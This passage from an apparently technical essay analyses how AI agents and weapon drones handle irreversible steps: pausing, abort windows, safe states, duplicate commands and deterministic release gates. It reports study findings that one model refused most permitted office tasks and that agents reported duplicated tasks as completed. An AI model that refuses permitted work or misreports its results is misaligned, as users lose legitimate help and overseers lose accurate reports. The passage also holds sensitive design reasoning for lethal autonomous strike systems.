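Their alternative is informed abstention, in which the agent pauses before its next action, names what is missing and takes a specific step to obtain it. Three kinds of gap should trigger a pause:

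- The instructions are incomplete. An order to attack "the truck" is not enough if there are two trucks, so the agent should ask which one.
- The agent cannot confirm a fact on which the action depends, such as whether the truck has moved. It should make one limited check and hand over to a person if the doubt remains.
- Nobody has authorized this particular action. An operator who approved a search has not thereby approved a strike.

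One study tested seven models on 144 simulated tasks in personnel administration and server management. The agent should have stopped in 120 of the tasks and had permission to proceed in the other 24. Without any instruction to be careful, Llama 3.1 8B stopped in 51% of the hazardous tasks and completed 92% of the permitted ones. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped in 62% and completed only 29%, so its caution was often misplaced. Telling GPT-4o to be careful made it stop more often when it should, but its completion rate on permitted tasks fell from 79% to 4%.

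When software outside the model enforced the pauses, the seven agents stopped in 88–91% of hazardous tasks and completed 75–92% of permitted ones. Some of that improvement may have come from the prompt, which in this version also told the agents not to ask again once a user had approved an action. There were only 24 permitted tasks, so each one changes the completion rate by about four percentage points.

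The case for abstaining is strongest when a pause does little harm, as in these office tasks. A vehicle may lose its target or run down its battery during a pause. Without a radio link, it can't ask anyone a question or hand over the decision, so its designers must choose in advance what it does instead, such as keeping the bomb and flying home.

### When failing to act is also permanent

Suppose a ship's sensors detect an object that may be a missile. If it is one and nobody intercepts it, the crew may die. Choosing not to intercept can therefore be irreversible too, and assigning that choice a value of zero would be a mistake.

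Let p now be the probability that the object is a missile, L the loss if it hits, and H the harm of shooting down something else, such as an airliner. If the ship has only one chance to fire, and interception always works, firing is better when

p > H/(H + L)

With H at 5 and L at 20, the threshold is 20%. The formula is the same as before, except that L replaces B. Counting the benefit of saving the ship as both a gain and an avoided loss would be a mistake.

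If the crew can wait for information that settles the question, with a chance s that they will still be able to intercept afterwards, firing now is better when

p > H/(H + (1 − s)L)

| Chance that interception is still possible after waiting (s) | Fire now only if the probability of a missile exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 70% | 45.5% |
| 95% | 83.3% |
| 99% | 96.2% |

At a probability of 90%, the crew should wait only if they are more than 97% certain that they could still intercept the missile afterwards. For the truck, waiting was the better choice whenever there was more than a 44% chance that the opportunity would remain. Both calculations involve a permanent mistake, but the thresholds differ because the crew would lose more by being late.

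Sometimes there are options besides waiting and firing, such as releasing decoys. If decoys protected the ship as well as firing did, and the loss from a false alarm were only 0.1, releasing them would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.5%. A low-loss measure like this can also leave more time to decide, and designers have other ways to extend that time.

The default, meaning what happens if nobody has decided when time runs out, should therefore depend on the step. Before the bomb release at step 30, the default should be to keep the bomb, because missing a truck usually does less harm than bombing a tractor by mistake. At step 38, the drone will come down whether or not the agent chooses a field, so the default should be the best landing site found so far. A ship's crew might set interception as the default, but only for objects that approach at missile speed in an area without civilian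 aircraft.

This argument is easy to misuse because exaggerating the urgency or the loss lowers the threshold for firing. If the agent estimates both during the mission, an error in either can lead it to fire too early. People should set H and L before the mission, and decide which measurements count as evidence of urgency. A parked truck that will probably still be there in ten minutes doesn't justify the low threshold used for an approaching missile.

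### Expected value and the law

The law of armed conflict prohibits attacks on civilians and attacks that are not directed at a specific military target, even if a planner's values for B and H give the attack a favourable expected value. In some of the situations that Atkinson and colleagues model, the policy with the lowest loss is to strike a randomly chosen location before any tip arrives, which would be an indiscriminate attack if the strike used a bomb.

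Planners must therefore remove unlawful options before comparing the rest, including any attack the attacker is legally required to cancel. The comparison also adds gains and losses that fall on different people. In the truck example, the attacker receives the gain, B, while people near the target may bear most of the loss, H. Test flights cannot measure how much their deaths should count, so a person must be accountable for the number used in the formula.

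## Keeping a step reversible for longer

Another look at a target is useful only if the drone can still turn away afterwards. Designers can allow this by placing the commit step later in the mission or by giving the vehicle a way to abort an action it has begun.

Many of the methods appear in the US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), which covers all kinds of uncrewed vehicles. Its operational precepts (numbered OSP) cover how people use a vehicle, and its design precepts (numbered DSP) cover how engineers build one. The precepts are recommendations, but a programme that departs from one should record its reasons and get approval for the added risk.

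### Moving the commit step later

In a simulator, a crash or a badly aimed bomb does no damage, and the planners can restart the mission. Before launch, the agent can fly all 40 steps of the strike mission many times, with different winds and with the radio link failing at different points. A rehearsal with the forecast wind would show the planners that a drone at the second search area lacks the charge to get home, before step 20 strands a real one. It would not show them that the truck is really a tractor, because a simulator contains only the objects someone has put in it.

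The agent's simulated commands must also be unable to reach a real weapon. The guide's example is disabling communication with the weapon's fire control while the system is in training mode. A rehearsal that shared a command channel with an armed drone would have the same flaw as Lemkin's shared database.

An energy reserve keeps the return flight possible when conditions change. In the earlier example, a drone 18 kilometres from base with half its charge could fly outward for another three minutes and 45 seconds and still get home, provided the headwind on the way back stayed at 5 metres per second. If the headwind rises to 8 metres per second, the drone needs 42.5% of a full charge to return from 18 kilometres, instead of 35%. Allowing for the stronger wind means turning back after about one minute and 37 seconds, which shortens the remaining outward flight by more than half.

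Some missions have to go further than that. For these, OSP-7 recommends that the operator be able to set alternative recovery points before or during the mission. This is meant to limit lost vehicles, capture by the enemy, property damage, deaths and unexploded weapons. Suppose the crew prepares a field nine kilometres from the second search area, on the way back to base. The drone has 26% of its charge left after its search and needs 20% to reach the field and land, so step 20 no longer strands it. Step 38 also becomes much safer, because the crew has inspected the landing site on the ground and the agent doesn't have to pick one from the air. The software still has to keep checking that the field is within reach.

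OSP-4 recommends loading and energising weapons as late as possible, because this limits how long people are exposed to a dangerous condition. If the chance of a crash is 0.1% per step, a drone that arms its bomb at step 28 has a 0.3% chance of crashing with the armed bomb still on board. If the crew arms the bomb before take-off at step 8, the chance is 2.3%.

With late arming, the agent detects a failed arming mechanism only near the target, when it has little time to respond. An operator who has to send the arming command also needs a working link there. Late arming would probably have made little difference in Zaporizhzhia, because the drone hit a wall close to its destination.

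A crew also needs a way to make an unused weapon safe again. The guide's example for DSP-12, the precept on safe recovery, is a drone that tries and fails to release a weapon, which may then be armed while still hanging from the aircraft. The design should let the crew make both the weapon and its rack safe after landing, and planners should consider who and what is at the landing site.

### The abort window

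The abort window is the time during which an action already begun can still be called off. Using it takes several steps, and all of them have to fit into the time available:

detection + decision + transmission + vehicle response < time left before the point of no return

Vehicle response here means the time between receiving the command and starting the manoeuvre. The point of no return already allows for the time the manoeuvre takes.

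A loitering munition is a small drone with a built-in warhead that circles until an operator chooses a target, then flies into it. AeroVironment, a US manufacturer, advertises a wave-off function for its Switchblade 300 that lets the operator call off an attack under way and later commit the munition to the same target or a different one.

These figures are invented and do not describe the Switchblade. A munition 800 metres from a truck begins its dive at 40 metres per second, so it will hit the truck in 20 seconds. It needs two seconds to pull clear, so it can abort the dive only in the first 18 seconds. During the dive, a person walks up to the truck.

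| | Operator with a good link | Operator with a poor link | Onboard software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, including video delay | 2.5 s | 4.0 s | 0.3 s |
| Decision | 3.0 s | 3.0 s | 0.1 s |
| Transmission | 0.5 s | 3.0 s | none |
| Vehicle response | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Total | 6.5 s | 10.5 s | 0.9 s |
| Latest moment the person can appear | 11.5 s into the dive | 7.5 s | 17.1 s |
| Distance to the truck at that moment | 340 m | 500 m | 116 m |

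Even with a good link, the operator cannot act on anything that first becomes visible in the last 340 metres, where the camera has its clearest view. At half the speed, with the same two seconds to pull clear, that distance falls to 170 metres. A slower dive therefore gives the operator a clearer view while there is still time to pull clear, but it also gives the target more time to drive away. Onboard software reacts much faster than the operator, but it helps only if it can recognise a person reliably.

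Designers should fill in such a table with slow times rather than average ones. If the design allows only for the average, an operator who usually decides in three seconds but occasionally takes six will sometimes decide too late.

The abort command also needs a reliable route to the vehicle. OSP-10 recommends separating the abort function from the AI software, so that the operator can override any AI function that would prevent an abort. The abort function may also need its own command path, because a fault that disables the normal controls could disable it too. Under DSP-8, the designer should list which functions an abort stops, test that the abort works, and make sure it leaves the vehicle in a safe state. Under the same precept, the operator must be able to individually abort a vehicle that ignores an order meant for its whole group.

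### When the link is jammed

An operator can call off an attack only if the wave-off command reaches the munition. If an enemy jams the link during the dive, the munition follows its programmed default. If that default is to continue, the munition may carry out an attack the operator wants to stop. Breaking off by default prevents this, but it lets the enemy defeat the weapon with a jammer.

Breaking off by default also takes time. The guide recommends that a vehicle revert to a safe state once it has unexpectedly lost communication for a predefined time. If that time is five seconds, the munition in the example needs about seven and a half seconds to declare the link lost, respond and pull clear. If jamming starts with less time than that left before impact, the munition hits the truck anyway. A timeout of half a second would cut the total to three seconds, but ordinary interference would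 then end many attacks that the operator wanted to continue. A designer could use a long timeout while the munition circles and a short one during the dive.

### Choosing a safe state

A vehicle that aborts has to do something next. The guide defines a safe state as one that poses an acceptable level of risk for the current operation and surroundings, so the same state can be safe in one phase and dangerous in another. It counts armed weapons as unsafe during transport but safe while engaging a target, "except to the enemy". Each of the usual choices fails in some conditions:

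| Safe state | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering or circling | There is charge to spare and the airspace is clear | The battery runs down, or the enemy can see the drone |
| Returning | The drone knows its position and has enough charge | The wind is too strong, satellite signals are jammed, or the drone would carry an armed weapon back to its crew |
| Idling | A ground vehicle is parked away from traffic, or a boat has open water around it | A boat drifts, blocks other vessels or falls into enemy hands |
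| Ditching | Nobody is below and the vehicle is expendable | People are below, or a live charge remains in the wreck |

A vehicle can end up with a bad fallback because nobody chose one. The guide notes that an aircraft with no programmed return point would keep flying out of range after losing its command link. It also describes an uncrewed boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat entered its preset safe state and spun until it ran out of fuel. A remote shut-off switch would have been an alternative.

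A safe state may also be safe for only a limited time. The strike drone, 18 kilometres from base with 15 percentage points of charge to spare, can circle for ten minutes while the operators try to restore the link. After that, it can no longer get home. Designers therefore need to specify a sequence of actions with conditions, such as circling for three minutes, then returning if the charge is sufficient and otherwise flying to the nearest prepared field. Ordinary software can recalculate every second which of these actions are still possible.

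### The US Navy's drone boats

A stopped vehicle can become dangerous, as accidents in 2025 showed. In May, more than a dozen drone boats idled automatically during a Navy exercise because they did not follow their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). The boats used Anduril's autonomy software, Lattice. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post hostile to Anduril, retells the newspaper's report and adds that the boats had rejected their inputs and become a potential hazard to other vessels. Crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning, according to the post. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

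In July, a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials worked on a software fault, another drone boat struck the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water, according to a Reuters report based on videos of the collision. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the stationary boat as adrift and the other as approaching at high speed. The boats came from rival manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies.

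In a separate test weeks earlier, a support boat was towing a BlackSea drone boat when the drone boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. Reuters does not say why the moving boat failed to avoid the stalled one.

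Idling may have kept the boats in May from acting on bad instructions, but it left them in the way of other vessels. If a designer makes idling the safe state for one boat, the rest of the fleet needs a way to detect that boat and steer around it. The towing accident raises a different problem, which is that a stopped boat can start moving again. The guide recommends treating a vehicle as unsafe until someone has verified its state, and shutting off propulsion in safe states to prevent uncommanded movement. Before attaching a tow line, a crew needs to know that the boat has stopped and that its engine cannot respond to a command.

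### When an acknowledgement is lost

Communication can also fail after a drone has carried out a command. An operator or an agent sends "release" and the drone drops a bomb, but the confirmation never arrives. If the sender assumes the command failed and repeats it, a drone carrying two bombs drops the second one too.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how agents handle this problem in office and software work. Li built LIMBO, a simulation of six services such as billing, email and software deployment, and deliberately disrupted the agents' requests. The instructions told the agents to perform every action exactly once. Their results depended heavily on what had happened to the request:

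| What happened to the request | What the agent could observe | Episodes with a duplicate, six strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| The service executed it, but the acknowledgement was lost | An error, then usually evidence that the action had worked | 0.5% |
| It was delayed and executed later | An error, then no sign of the action | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | A normal success message | 74% |

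The strongest models rarely duplicated an action after a simple lost acknowledgement, because they checked before trying again. When a request was still on its way, this check found no record of the action, so they sent the request again. In all 123 episodes where an agent waited at least a minute before resending, the action still happened more than once. Nearly all of these agents were reading records that lagged behind events. In the 84 episodes where the agent never repeated a delayed request, there were almost no duplicates.

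Li also proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem. The argument applies to a drone operator who sends "release" and gets no reply. The command may be lost, or it may be waiting in a radio relay. Until it arrives, every reading from the bomb rack is the same in both cases. A rule that guarantees a release when the command is lost must eventually resend it, so the rule will also resend a command that is only delayed. If the delayed command then arrives, the drone executes both. Checking is reliable only if there is a known limit on how long a command can be delayed.

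The standard remedy in software is an idempotency key, a unique label attached to each intended action. The receiving system remembers which keys it has already handled and ignores repeats. When Li let every write in LIMBO accept a key, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 delayed requests that agents repeated with the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the second. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, agents still reported the task as completed.

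*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) also shows that the receiving system matters. It tested a rule that repeats a failed call up to three times, in cases where the service had carried out the action but the acknowledgement was lost. The rule produced duplicates in 53% of trials with two small Llama models, 66% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51% with GLM-5.2, so using a newer model did not make it safe. Adding keys lowered the rate for the Llama models only to 45%, because just three of the 12 tasks used services that recognised them. When all 12 did, tests with the two newer models produced no duplicates.

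Repeating a command was safe when the failure came before the service had changed anything. When a failure interrupted a change halfway, automatically repeating the command never recovered the task. Checking the service's state first recovered one of the four tasks where this was tried, but in another a leftover lock file blocked the repair. A drone can also get stuck halfway, for example with a bomb armed but jammed in its rack, so designers need to plan a way out of each intermediate state.

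### Executing a command at most once

A vehicle's software has to recognise a repeated command even if the agent words it differently. Wang and colleagues point out that a model generates its request again on each attempt, so a key calculated from the original text may not match. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses a key calculated from the agent's identity, the action, its content and a time interval. A retry in the next interval would look like a new action if software recalculated the key. If the key were based only on content, two intended strikes on the same target would look like one.

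A safer method is for ordinary software to number each authorised release before sending the command. Every copy of "release 1" then carries the same number, and releasing a second bomb requires a "release 2" command with its own authorisation.

The drone must also retain the number if it loses power. It cannot drop a bomb and record the drop in a single indivisible operation, so one has to come first. If it drops the bomb first and restarts before recording the drop, it may execute a repeated command and drop another. If it records the drop first and then restarts, it may never drop the bomb. Recording first ensures that a command executes at most once, though sometimes it won't execute. For an irreversible action, that is usually the better failure, because an extra bomb can't be taken back, while someone can still authorise a new release after checking the rack.

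Numbering a command does not stop it from arriving too late. A release command delayed by 40 seconds could drop a bomb on whatever the drone is flying over by then. The guide therefore suggests setting a time of validity for safety-significant commands and limiting how long undelivered messages remain valid. An expiry time also provides the limit that Li's proof requires. If a release command expires after two seconds, the clocks agree to within a tenth of a second, and rack readings arrive within one second, then the operator can rely on a reading that arrives 3.1 seconds after the command was sent. An earlier reading may have been taken before the command expired, so a bomb shown on the rack could still be released.

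The sender should therefore never repeat an irreversible command just because the vehicle hasn't replied. It should query the vehicle's state and, if the answer remains unclear, plan for both possibilities. If a drone doesn't confirm that it released a bomb, nobody should order another release, and the landing crew should treat the drone as still carrying an armed bomb. *RetryBench* (2026) similarly scores a software agent's unjustified retry as an error even if it causes no duplicate, because the same retry could cause one another time.

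The sender should repeat an abort command until the vehicle confirms it, because ordering a bomb to be made safe twice has the same effect as ordering it once. This works only if the command names the desired state. A command that switches between "armed" and "safe" would rearm the bomb if it executed twice. Similarly, "fly to this position" is harmless to repeat, but "fly 200 metres north" moves the drone 400 metres if it executes twice.

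### Undo and damage confinement

Some actions cannot be undone, however long they are delayed. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose treating these actions separately from those that can be undone. GoEX is software that executes the actions a language model generates. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to judge the code beforehand. They would therefore let the agent act first and have a person review the outcome, provided that the person can undo the action or the possible damage is limited.

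Undoing an action requires preparation. For example, GoEX could keep a local copy of an email before deleting it. This takes storage and the right permissions, so the GoEX paper also suggests grouping actions and saving the state only at certain points. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, it proposes damage confinement, which limits the harm an agent could do. For instance, a user might let an agent read email but not send it.

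Reviewing results afterwards suits a search leg, because an operator can look at the track and send the drone back while it has enough battery. A bomb release cannot be undone after review, so damage confinement is more useful there. The crew can load one bomb instead of four, choose a smaller explosive charge, or fence off a town on the drone's map. These measures lower H, the harm from a wrong action, without making the action reversible. If a smaller charge reduced H from 5 to 2 while B stayed at 1, the agent would need to be 66.7% sure instead of 83.3% for acting to be better than never acting. The agent must also not be able to change these limits, for example by redrawing the fence around the town.

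## Automatic checks before an irreversible step

Numbering release commands and letting them expire only helps if a gate on the vehicle enforces the rules. A gate is a check that a command must pass before the vehicle can execute a commit step. The agent can propose the step, but only the gate can issue the command that carries it out. Lemkin's code freeze was not a gate, because nothing enforced it.

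The Department of Defense's 2021 guide coined the term "deterministic checkpoint" for a way to limit the unpredictable behaviour of AI. Deterministic software always gives the same output for the same input, but the guide's term also covers review by a human operator, whose answers can vary from day to day. For an agent, the useful checkpoint is fixed software that engineers can test in full before the mission.

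### One request, from proposal to log

In the guide's sequence, the checkpoint gives the autonomous function a task, compares the resulting plan with set bounds, and authorises the plan if it stays within them. If a human has to approve that kind of action, the checkpoint sends the plan and the comparison results to the operator. The bounds can limit how long a function runs, where it operates and how much it influences the vehicle's movement.

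At step 30 of the strike mission, the agent requests the release of bomb 1 on target 7. The rules and readings here are invented:

| Check | Rule set before launch | Reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Aim point at least 100 m inside the permitted area | 340 m inside, give or take 15 m | Pass |
| Time | Between 14:00 and 15:00 | 14:29:40 | Pass |
| Vehicle state | Strike phase, bomb 1 armed, height 300–500 m | All three met | Pass |
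| Target image | No more than 2 seconds old | 1.2 seconds | Pass |
| Authorisation | Covers target 7 and release 1, not yet used | Matches | Pass |
| Expiry | Authorisation still valid | Expired at 14:29:30 | Fail |

A drone's request to release its bomb fails the automatic check because the authorisation expired ten seconds earlier. The designers might have the check refer an expired authorisation to the operator if the link works, and otherwise refuse the request so that the drone keeps its bomb. If the aim point is outside the permitted area, they might have the check refuse outright. Under DSP-7, the vehicle should reject any command that is invalid for its current state and tell the operator immediately.

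The gate should take its readings directly from the instruments. If it relied on the agent's report of the drone's position, an agent that had the position wrong would pass the location check. The gate should treat a missing reading as a failed check. The gate's permission, like the release command, should expire quickly.

After each check, the gate logs the request, the readings, the version of the rules and the result. A series of refusals may be the first sign that the agent is acting on an earlier error. The log cannot show how many bad requests the gate allowed, so testers have to measure that by submitting requests they know are wrong.

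Six pass-or-fail checks have 64 possible combinations of results, and only one should lead to a release. Engineers can test all 64, along with readings just inside and just outside each limit. They cannot test a language model as thoroughly because the images and text it could receive are practically unlimited.

Refusing a movement command is often not enough, because an aircraft without a new command continues on its last one. The guide cites ASTM F3269-17, an aviation standard in which a safety monitor watches a complex function and simpler, well-tested software can take over to recover the aircraft. A check that can block movement commands therefore needs an alternative action ready, such as a level turn away from the boundary.

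### Separating the gate from the agent

DSP-4 states that systems that release weapons and other hazardous energy "cannot be controlled by AI functionality". The same guide allows a vehicle's controller to be software, and OSP-8 permits a release with that controller's consent under criteria an operator has set or verified. One way to satisfy both is to have the agent request a release and conventional software decide whether to allow it.

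DSP-9 recommends partitioning safety-significant software physically and functionally, so that a fault elsewhere cannot corrupt it. The guide's example is a ground vehicle that runs its stability checks and autonomous navigation on different processors. With this separation, the strike drone's gate would keep working if the agent's computer crashed or was overloaded, and the agent could not edit the gate's rules.

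An earlier draft, described in *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Fornoff, 2018), required that designers "shall" partition non-deterministic software as well as safety-critical software. The 2021 version says only that safety-significant software "should be appropriately" partitioned, which leaves more to the designer's judgement. Fornoff explains that a separate gate is needed because, once no human is in the loop, fixed bounding software validates what the autonomous function does in real time.

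A gate should also be small. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), the predecessor of the 2021 guide, recommends that safety-critical software contain only the functions it needs. It cites the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that massively overdosed six patients between June 1985 and January 1987 and contained code reused from earlier models.

### What fuze designers learned

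Long before AI agents existed, engineers faced a similar problem with fuzes, the devices that set off a munition's main charge. A fuze has to work at the target but never in a warehouse or beside its crew. Redington (2024) recounts in *Proving Fuze Safety*, a US Army briefing, that fuzes up to the First World War mostly relied on one safety mechanism and were prone to going off unintentionally. Fuzes of the Second World War introduced a requirement for two independent "environments" before arming, meaning physical conditions that show the munition has been launched, such as the force of being fired from a gun. A dropped shell may experience one of these conditions but is unlikely to experience both.

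The US standard for fuze safety, MIL-STD-1316, limits the chance of an accident at each stage:

| Stage | Unintended arming | Unintended detonation |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before leaving the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before reaching a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

The analysis behind these numbers is mainly meant to show that no single fault can defeat the design. Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 cases would together meet the limit of 1 in 1,000,000 if they failed independently. But if a single fault also disabled both once in 10,000 cases, the risk of both failing would be about 1 in 9,900, roughly 100 times the limit.

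Redington explains that designers can assume a software path will certainly fail, as long as an independent safeguard still keeps the overall risk within the limit. They then don't have to analyse software that is too complex to analyse well. Designers can treat an AI agent the same way. If they assume that it will request a release at the worst possible moment, they can check whether the remaining safeguards are good enough without knowing the agent's error rate.

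The current edition of MIL-STD-1316 is Revision F, dated 18 August 2017. A one-page notice, the US Military's *Fuze Design, Safety Criteria for* (2023), validated it in February 2023. Ostar-Exel and Picinic report in *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (2026) that work on Revision G has started, and they list AI and uncrewed munitions among the developments affecting the standards.

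The older standards are hard to apply to small drones because a multirotor takes off gently, so its launch provides much weaker physical evidence than the firing of a gun. Ostar-Exel and Picinic describe new guidelines, JOTP-057, for remotely controlled fuzes on lethal drones. A July 2025 memo also adds time pressure by requiring weapons boards to respond within 30 days to requests to arm small drones.

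### Two messages before firing

Both US guides apply the idea of independent safeguards to commands. Firing a weapon should take at least two messages in the right order, one to arm and one to fire, each resulting from a separate action by the controller. At least one of them should come from outside the vehicle that carries the weapon. If a single onboard agent sent both the arming command at step 28 and the release command at step 30, one misreading of an image could produce both.

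In 2007 this was a separate precept, DSP-15, worded with "shall". The 2021 guide moved it into the detailed considerations under DSP-4 and DSP-10 and changed the word to "should". According to the 2007 guide, the choice between the two words reflects the safety community's level of concern. But the 2021 guide uses "should" in all its precepts, so the loss of separate status is a clearer demotion than the change of verb. However, the 2021 guide also added the sentence in DSP-4 that keeps AI from controlling release systems.

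The Department of Defense's 2007 text also explains that independence requires that a vehicle that has already selected a target not fire when it receives only the command to arm. In one example, a location check prevents an aircraft from arming its weapon outside a selected area, and the command to fire comes from a different source.

Another example under the same precept shows how much a single human action can authorize. Once someone switches on a Navy system's AUTO-SPECIAL mode, the software detects aircraft or missiles, decides which are threats and engages them without further human input. Human consent can also serve as a gate, and designing it includes deciding how much one approval should cover.

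### What a gate achieves

Suppose that 10.7% of the agent's release requests rest on an earlier error, the long-run contamination level calculated for a recovery rate of 0.25. A gate detects 90% of these requests but also refuses 10% of sound ones by mistake. Of 10,000 requests, 1,070 rest on an error and the gate allows 107 of them. It also allows 8,037 of the 8,930 sound requests. The share of permitted actions that still rest on an error is

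107/(107 + 8,037) = 1.3%

If a second gate had the same detection rate as the first and its errors were fully independent of the first gate's, it would allow about 11 of the 107 bad requests and 7,233 of the sound ones. That would lower the share of bad requests among those allowed to 0.15%.

The result depends heavily on how often the agent repairs its mistakes, and a gate does not make up for an agent that rarely does. With the recovery rate estimated from terminal work, 53% of missions were contaminated after 30 steps. One gate would then leave 11% of permitted actions based on an error, and two independent gates would leave 1.4%.

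The second gate also has a cost. The first refuses 893 sound requests in 10,000, and the two together refuse 1,697. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm H from a wrong release and the gain B from a right one. If a refusal gains and loses nothing, and B is 1 and H is 5 as before, the expected values per request are:

| | Expected value |
|---|---|
| No gate | 0.36 |
| One gate | 0.75 |
| Two independent gates | 0.72 |

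At these values the second gate does slightly more harm than good, because it stops about eight sound releases for every bad one. It becomes worthwhile once H is more than 8.3 times B. Many people would set H far above that threshold for a bomb that could kill bystanders. Even the first gate may be unnecessary for a camera movement.

Letting the agent retry after a refusal also reduces wrongful refusals but allows more errors through. If the gate's errors are independent between attempts, allowing one retry means it refuses only 89 sound requests in 10,000, but the share of permitted actions resting on an error rises from 1.3% to 2.2%. With five attempts, a bad request has a 41% chance of getting through. Even a deterministic gate can give a different answer on a retry, because readings vary from second to second and the agent can reposition the drone or amend its request. The gate should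 therefore count attempts and, after a set number, refer the request to a person or end the attack.

### Checks that fail together

Two gates that use the same satellite receiver will both accept a false position if an enemy falsifies the signal. They will also share errors if both use a map with a boundary in the wrong place, or if both use copies of one model to judge whether an image shows a truck. To see the effect, suppose that some errors are invisible to both gates for such a reason, but that each gate still detects 90% of errors overall and their mistakes are otherwise independent.

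| Arrangement | Bad requests allowed per 10,000 | Share of permitted actions resting on an error |
|---|---|---|
| One gate | 107 | 1.3% |
| Two gates, no shared blind spot | 11 | 0.15% |
| Two gates, 1% of errors invisible to both | 19 | 0.27% |
| Two gates, 5% invisible to both | 56 | 0.77% |
| Two gates, 10% invisible to both | 107 | 1.5% |

A shared blind spot covering one error in 20 makes bad releases about five times as common as with independent gates. In the last row, the second gate catches nothing that the first one missed. The share of releases that are bad is even slightly higher than with a single gate, because the second gate still blocks some sound requests.

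Testing each gate separately would show 90% detection in every row. To find the blind spot, testers have to give both gates the same bad requests and count how many both allow. At 10% contamination of this kind, they need a deliberate test set, because the drone's own missions would supply only about one bad request in nine.

DSP-10 calls for designers to minimise common-cause failures and include at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent a release alone. It also suggests storing safety-significant data in more than one area of memory and comparing the copies before use. This protects against a corrupted memory chip, but if the planner typed the wrong boundary, the copies will match and the comparison won't catch the error. Having a second person draw the boundary independently from a different map would be better protection against that mistake.

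Checks can differ in what they measure as well as in who prepared them. A satellite receiver and an inertial navigation unit, which tracks position from the vehicle's own movements, rarely fail for the same reason. But if the software constantly corrects the inertial unit with satellite data, a false satellite signal can gradually make both position readings wrong.

No analysis finds every shared cause in advance. Redington warns that the results depend on the analysis's assumptions, and that safety-critical systems keep failing in new ways, most of which involve people. In one of his examples, certified components failed because somebody had marked them "pass".

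### Autonomous flight termination

Some rockets carry an autonomous flight termination system, whose software can order the rocket's destruction without human approval if the flight becomes dangerous. Before launch, people load rules into the system. A typical rule sets a boundary that the rocket's predicted point of impact must not cross. During flight, the software checks the rocket's measured position and speed against these rules.

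The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) sets common requirements for US test ranges, including NASA's. Unless a range agrees to an alternative, an autonomous system must order termination within 250 milliseconds of a violation. The system has to act before the rocket endangers a protected area, and before the rocket breaks up and destroys the termination system.

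Speed is a strong argument for leaving this decision to software. A rocket travelling at 2 kilometres per second covers 500 metres in 250 milliseconds, and would cover 6 kilometres if a safety officer took three seconds to recognise the problem and press a button. Onboard software also needs no radio link to the ground.

The system behind that decision must not have a single point of failure, and engineers must be able to verify each redundant path after assembly. The software has to pass an integrity test, and the unit runs a self-test whenever it powers up. By default, hardware must still work after at least five times its expected number of operations. Safety staff at the range review the design and the tests, and the design comes under formal change control after its final review. The company flying the rocket cannot activate the system without the safety staff's approval.

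Several of these rules are the opposite of those for a bomb. A failed self-test must not disable a termination component, and the system must not contain protective devices that could switch it off during an abnormal flight. A bomb's release gate should block the release if it detects a fault in itself, but a faulty termination system should still be able to destroy the rocket, because a rocket heading for a town may do more harm if it keeps flying. Designers must also prevent accidental termination, but they cannot do so by having the system block termination whenever there is doubt.

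Engineers are willing to let flight termination software take an irreversible action alone, but this provides little support for letting an agent loop do the same. The termination unit makes one decision by checking measurements against limits that people set beforehand. It does not interpret orders or choose targets, and engineers can test it by replaying thousands of simulated flights that pass close to the limits. An agent's inputs are open-ended, and each of its actions changes its later inputs. The termination unit is structurally much more like the gate than the agent.

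### What a gate cannot check

The gate at step 30 can confirm that the operator authorised an attack on target 7 and that the bomb will fall on its recorded coordinates, but not that the object there is a military truck. If the agent mislabelled a tractor as a military truck at step 26, every check in the table could still pass.

An average detection rate hides this gap. Suppose half of the contaminated requests involve a wrong target, and the gate detects every other kind of error but never a wrong target. With 10% false alarms, 6.2% of the permitted releases would be aimed at the wrong object. A second gate of the same kind would raise that to 6.9%, because it would refuse some sound requests and none of the wrong-target ones. To reduce the figure, the designer needs a check that provides new evidence about the object, such as an image from another angle or a person's judgement. Ordinary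 software can enforce a rule that two separate classifiers must agree, but the classifiers will still make mistakes.

A target's circumstances can change after it has been correctly identified. The 2007 guide warns that an uncrewed vehicle could deliver a weapon to a target that is no longer hostile, where a human might have noticed the change. A rule about the age of the image reduces this risk but does not enable the gate to recognise surrender. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) attributes autonomous systems' vulnerability to deception partly to their lack of common sense and of a frame of reference for recognising faulty data. A fixed gate has even less of either than a language model, so it will accept a false reading within the permitted range.

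A gate that acts only on requests also misses failures to act. If the strike drone flies too far from base and the agent fails to turn back, no command reaches the gate when the battery margin runs out. Ordinary software has to monitor the margin continuously and start the return itself.

An automatic check enforces its rules even when the people who wrote them made a mistake. If planners used an old map and included a school in the permitted area, the check will accept the school as a permitted location.

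## Human approval of an irreversible step

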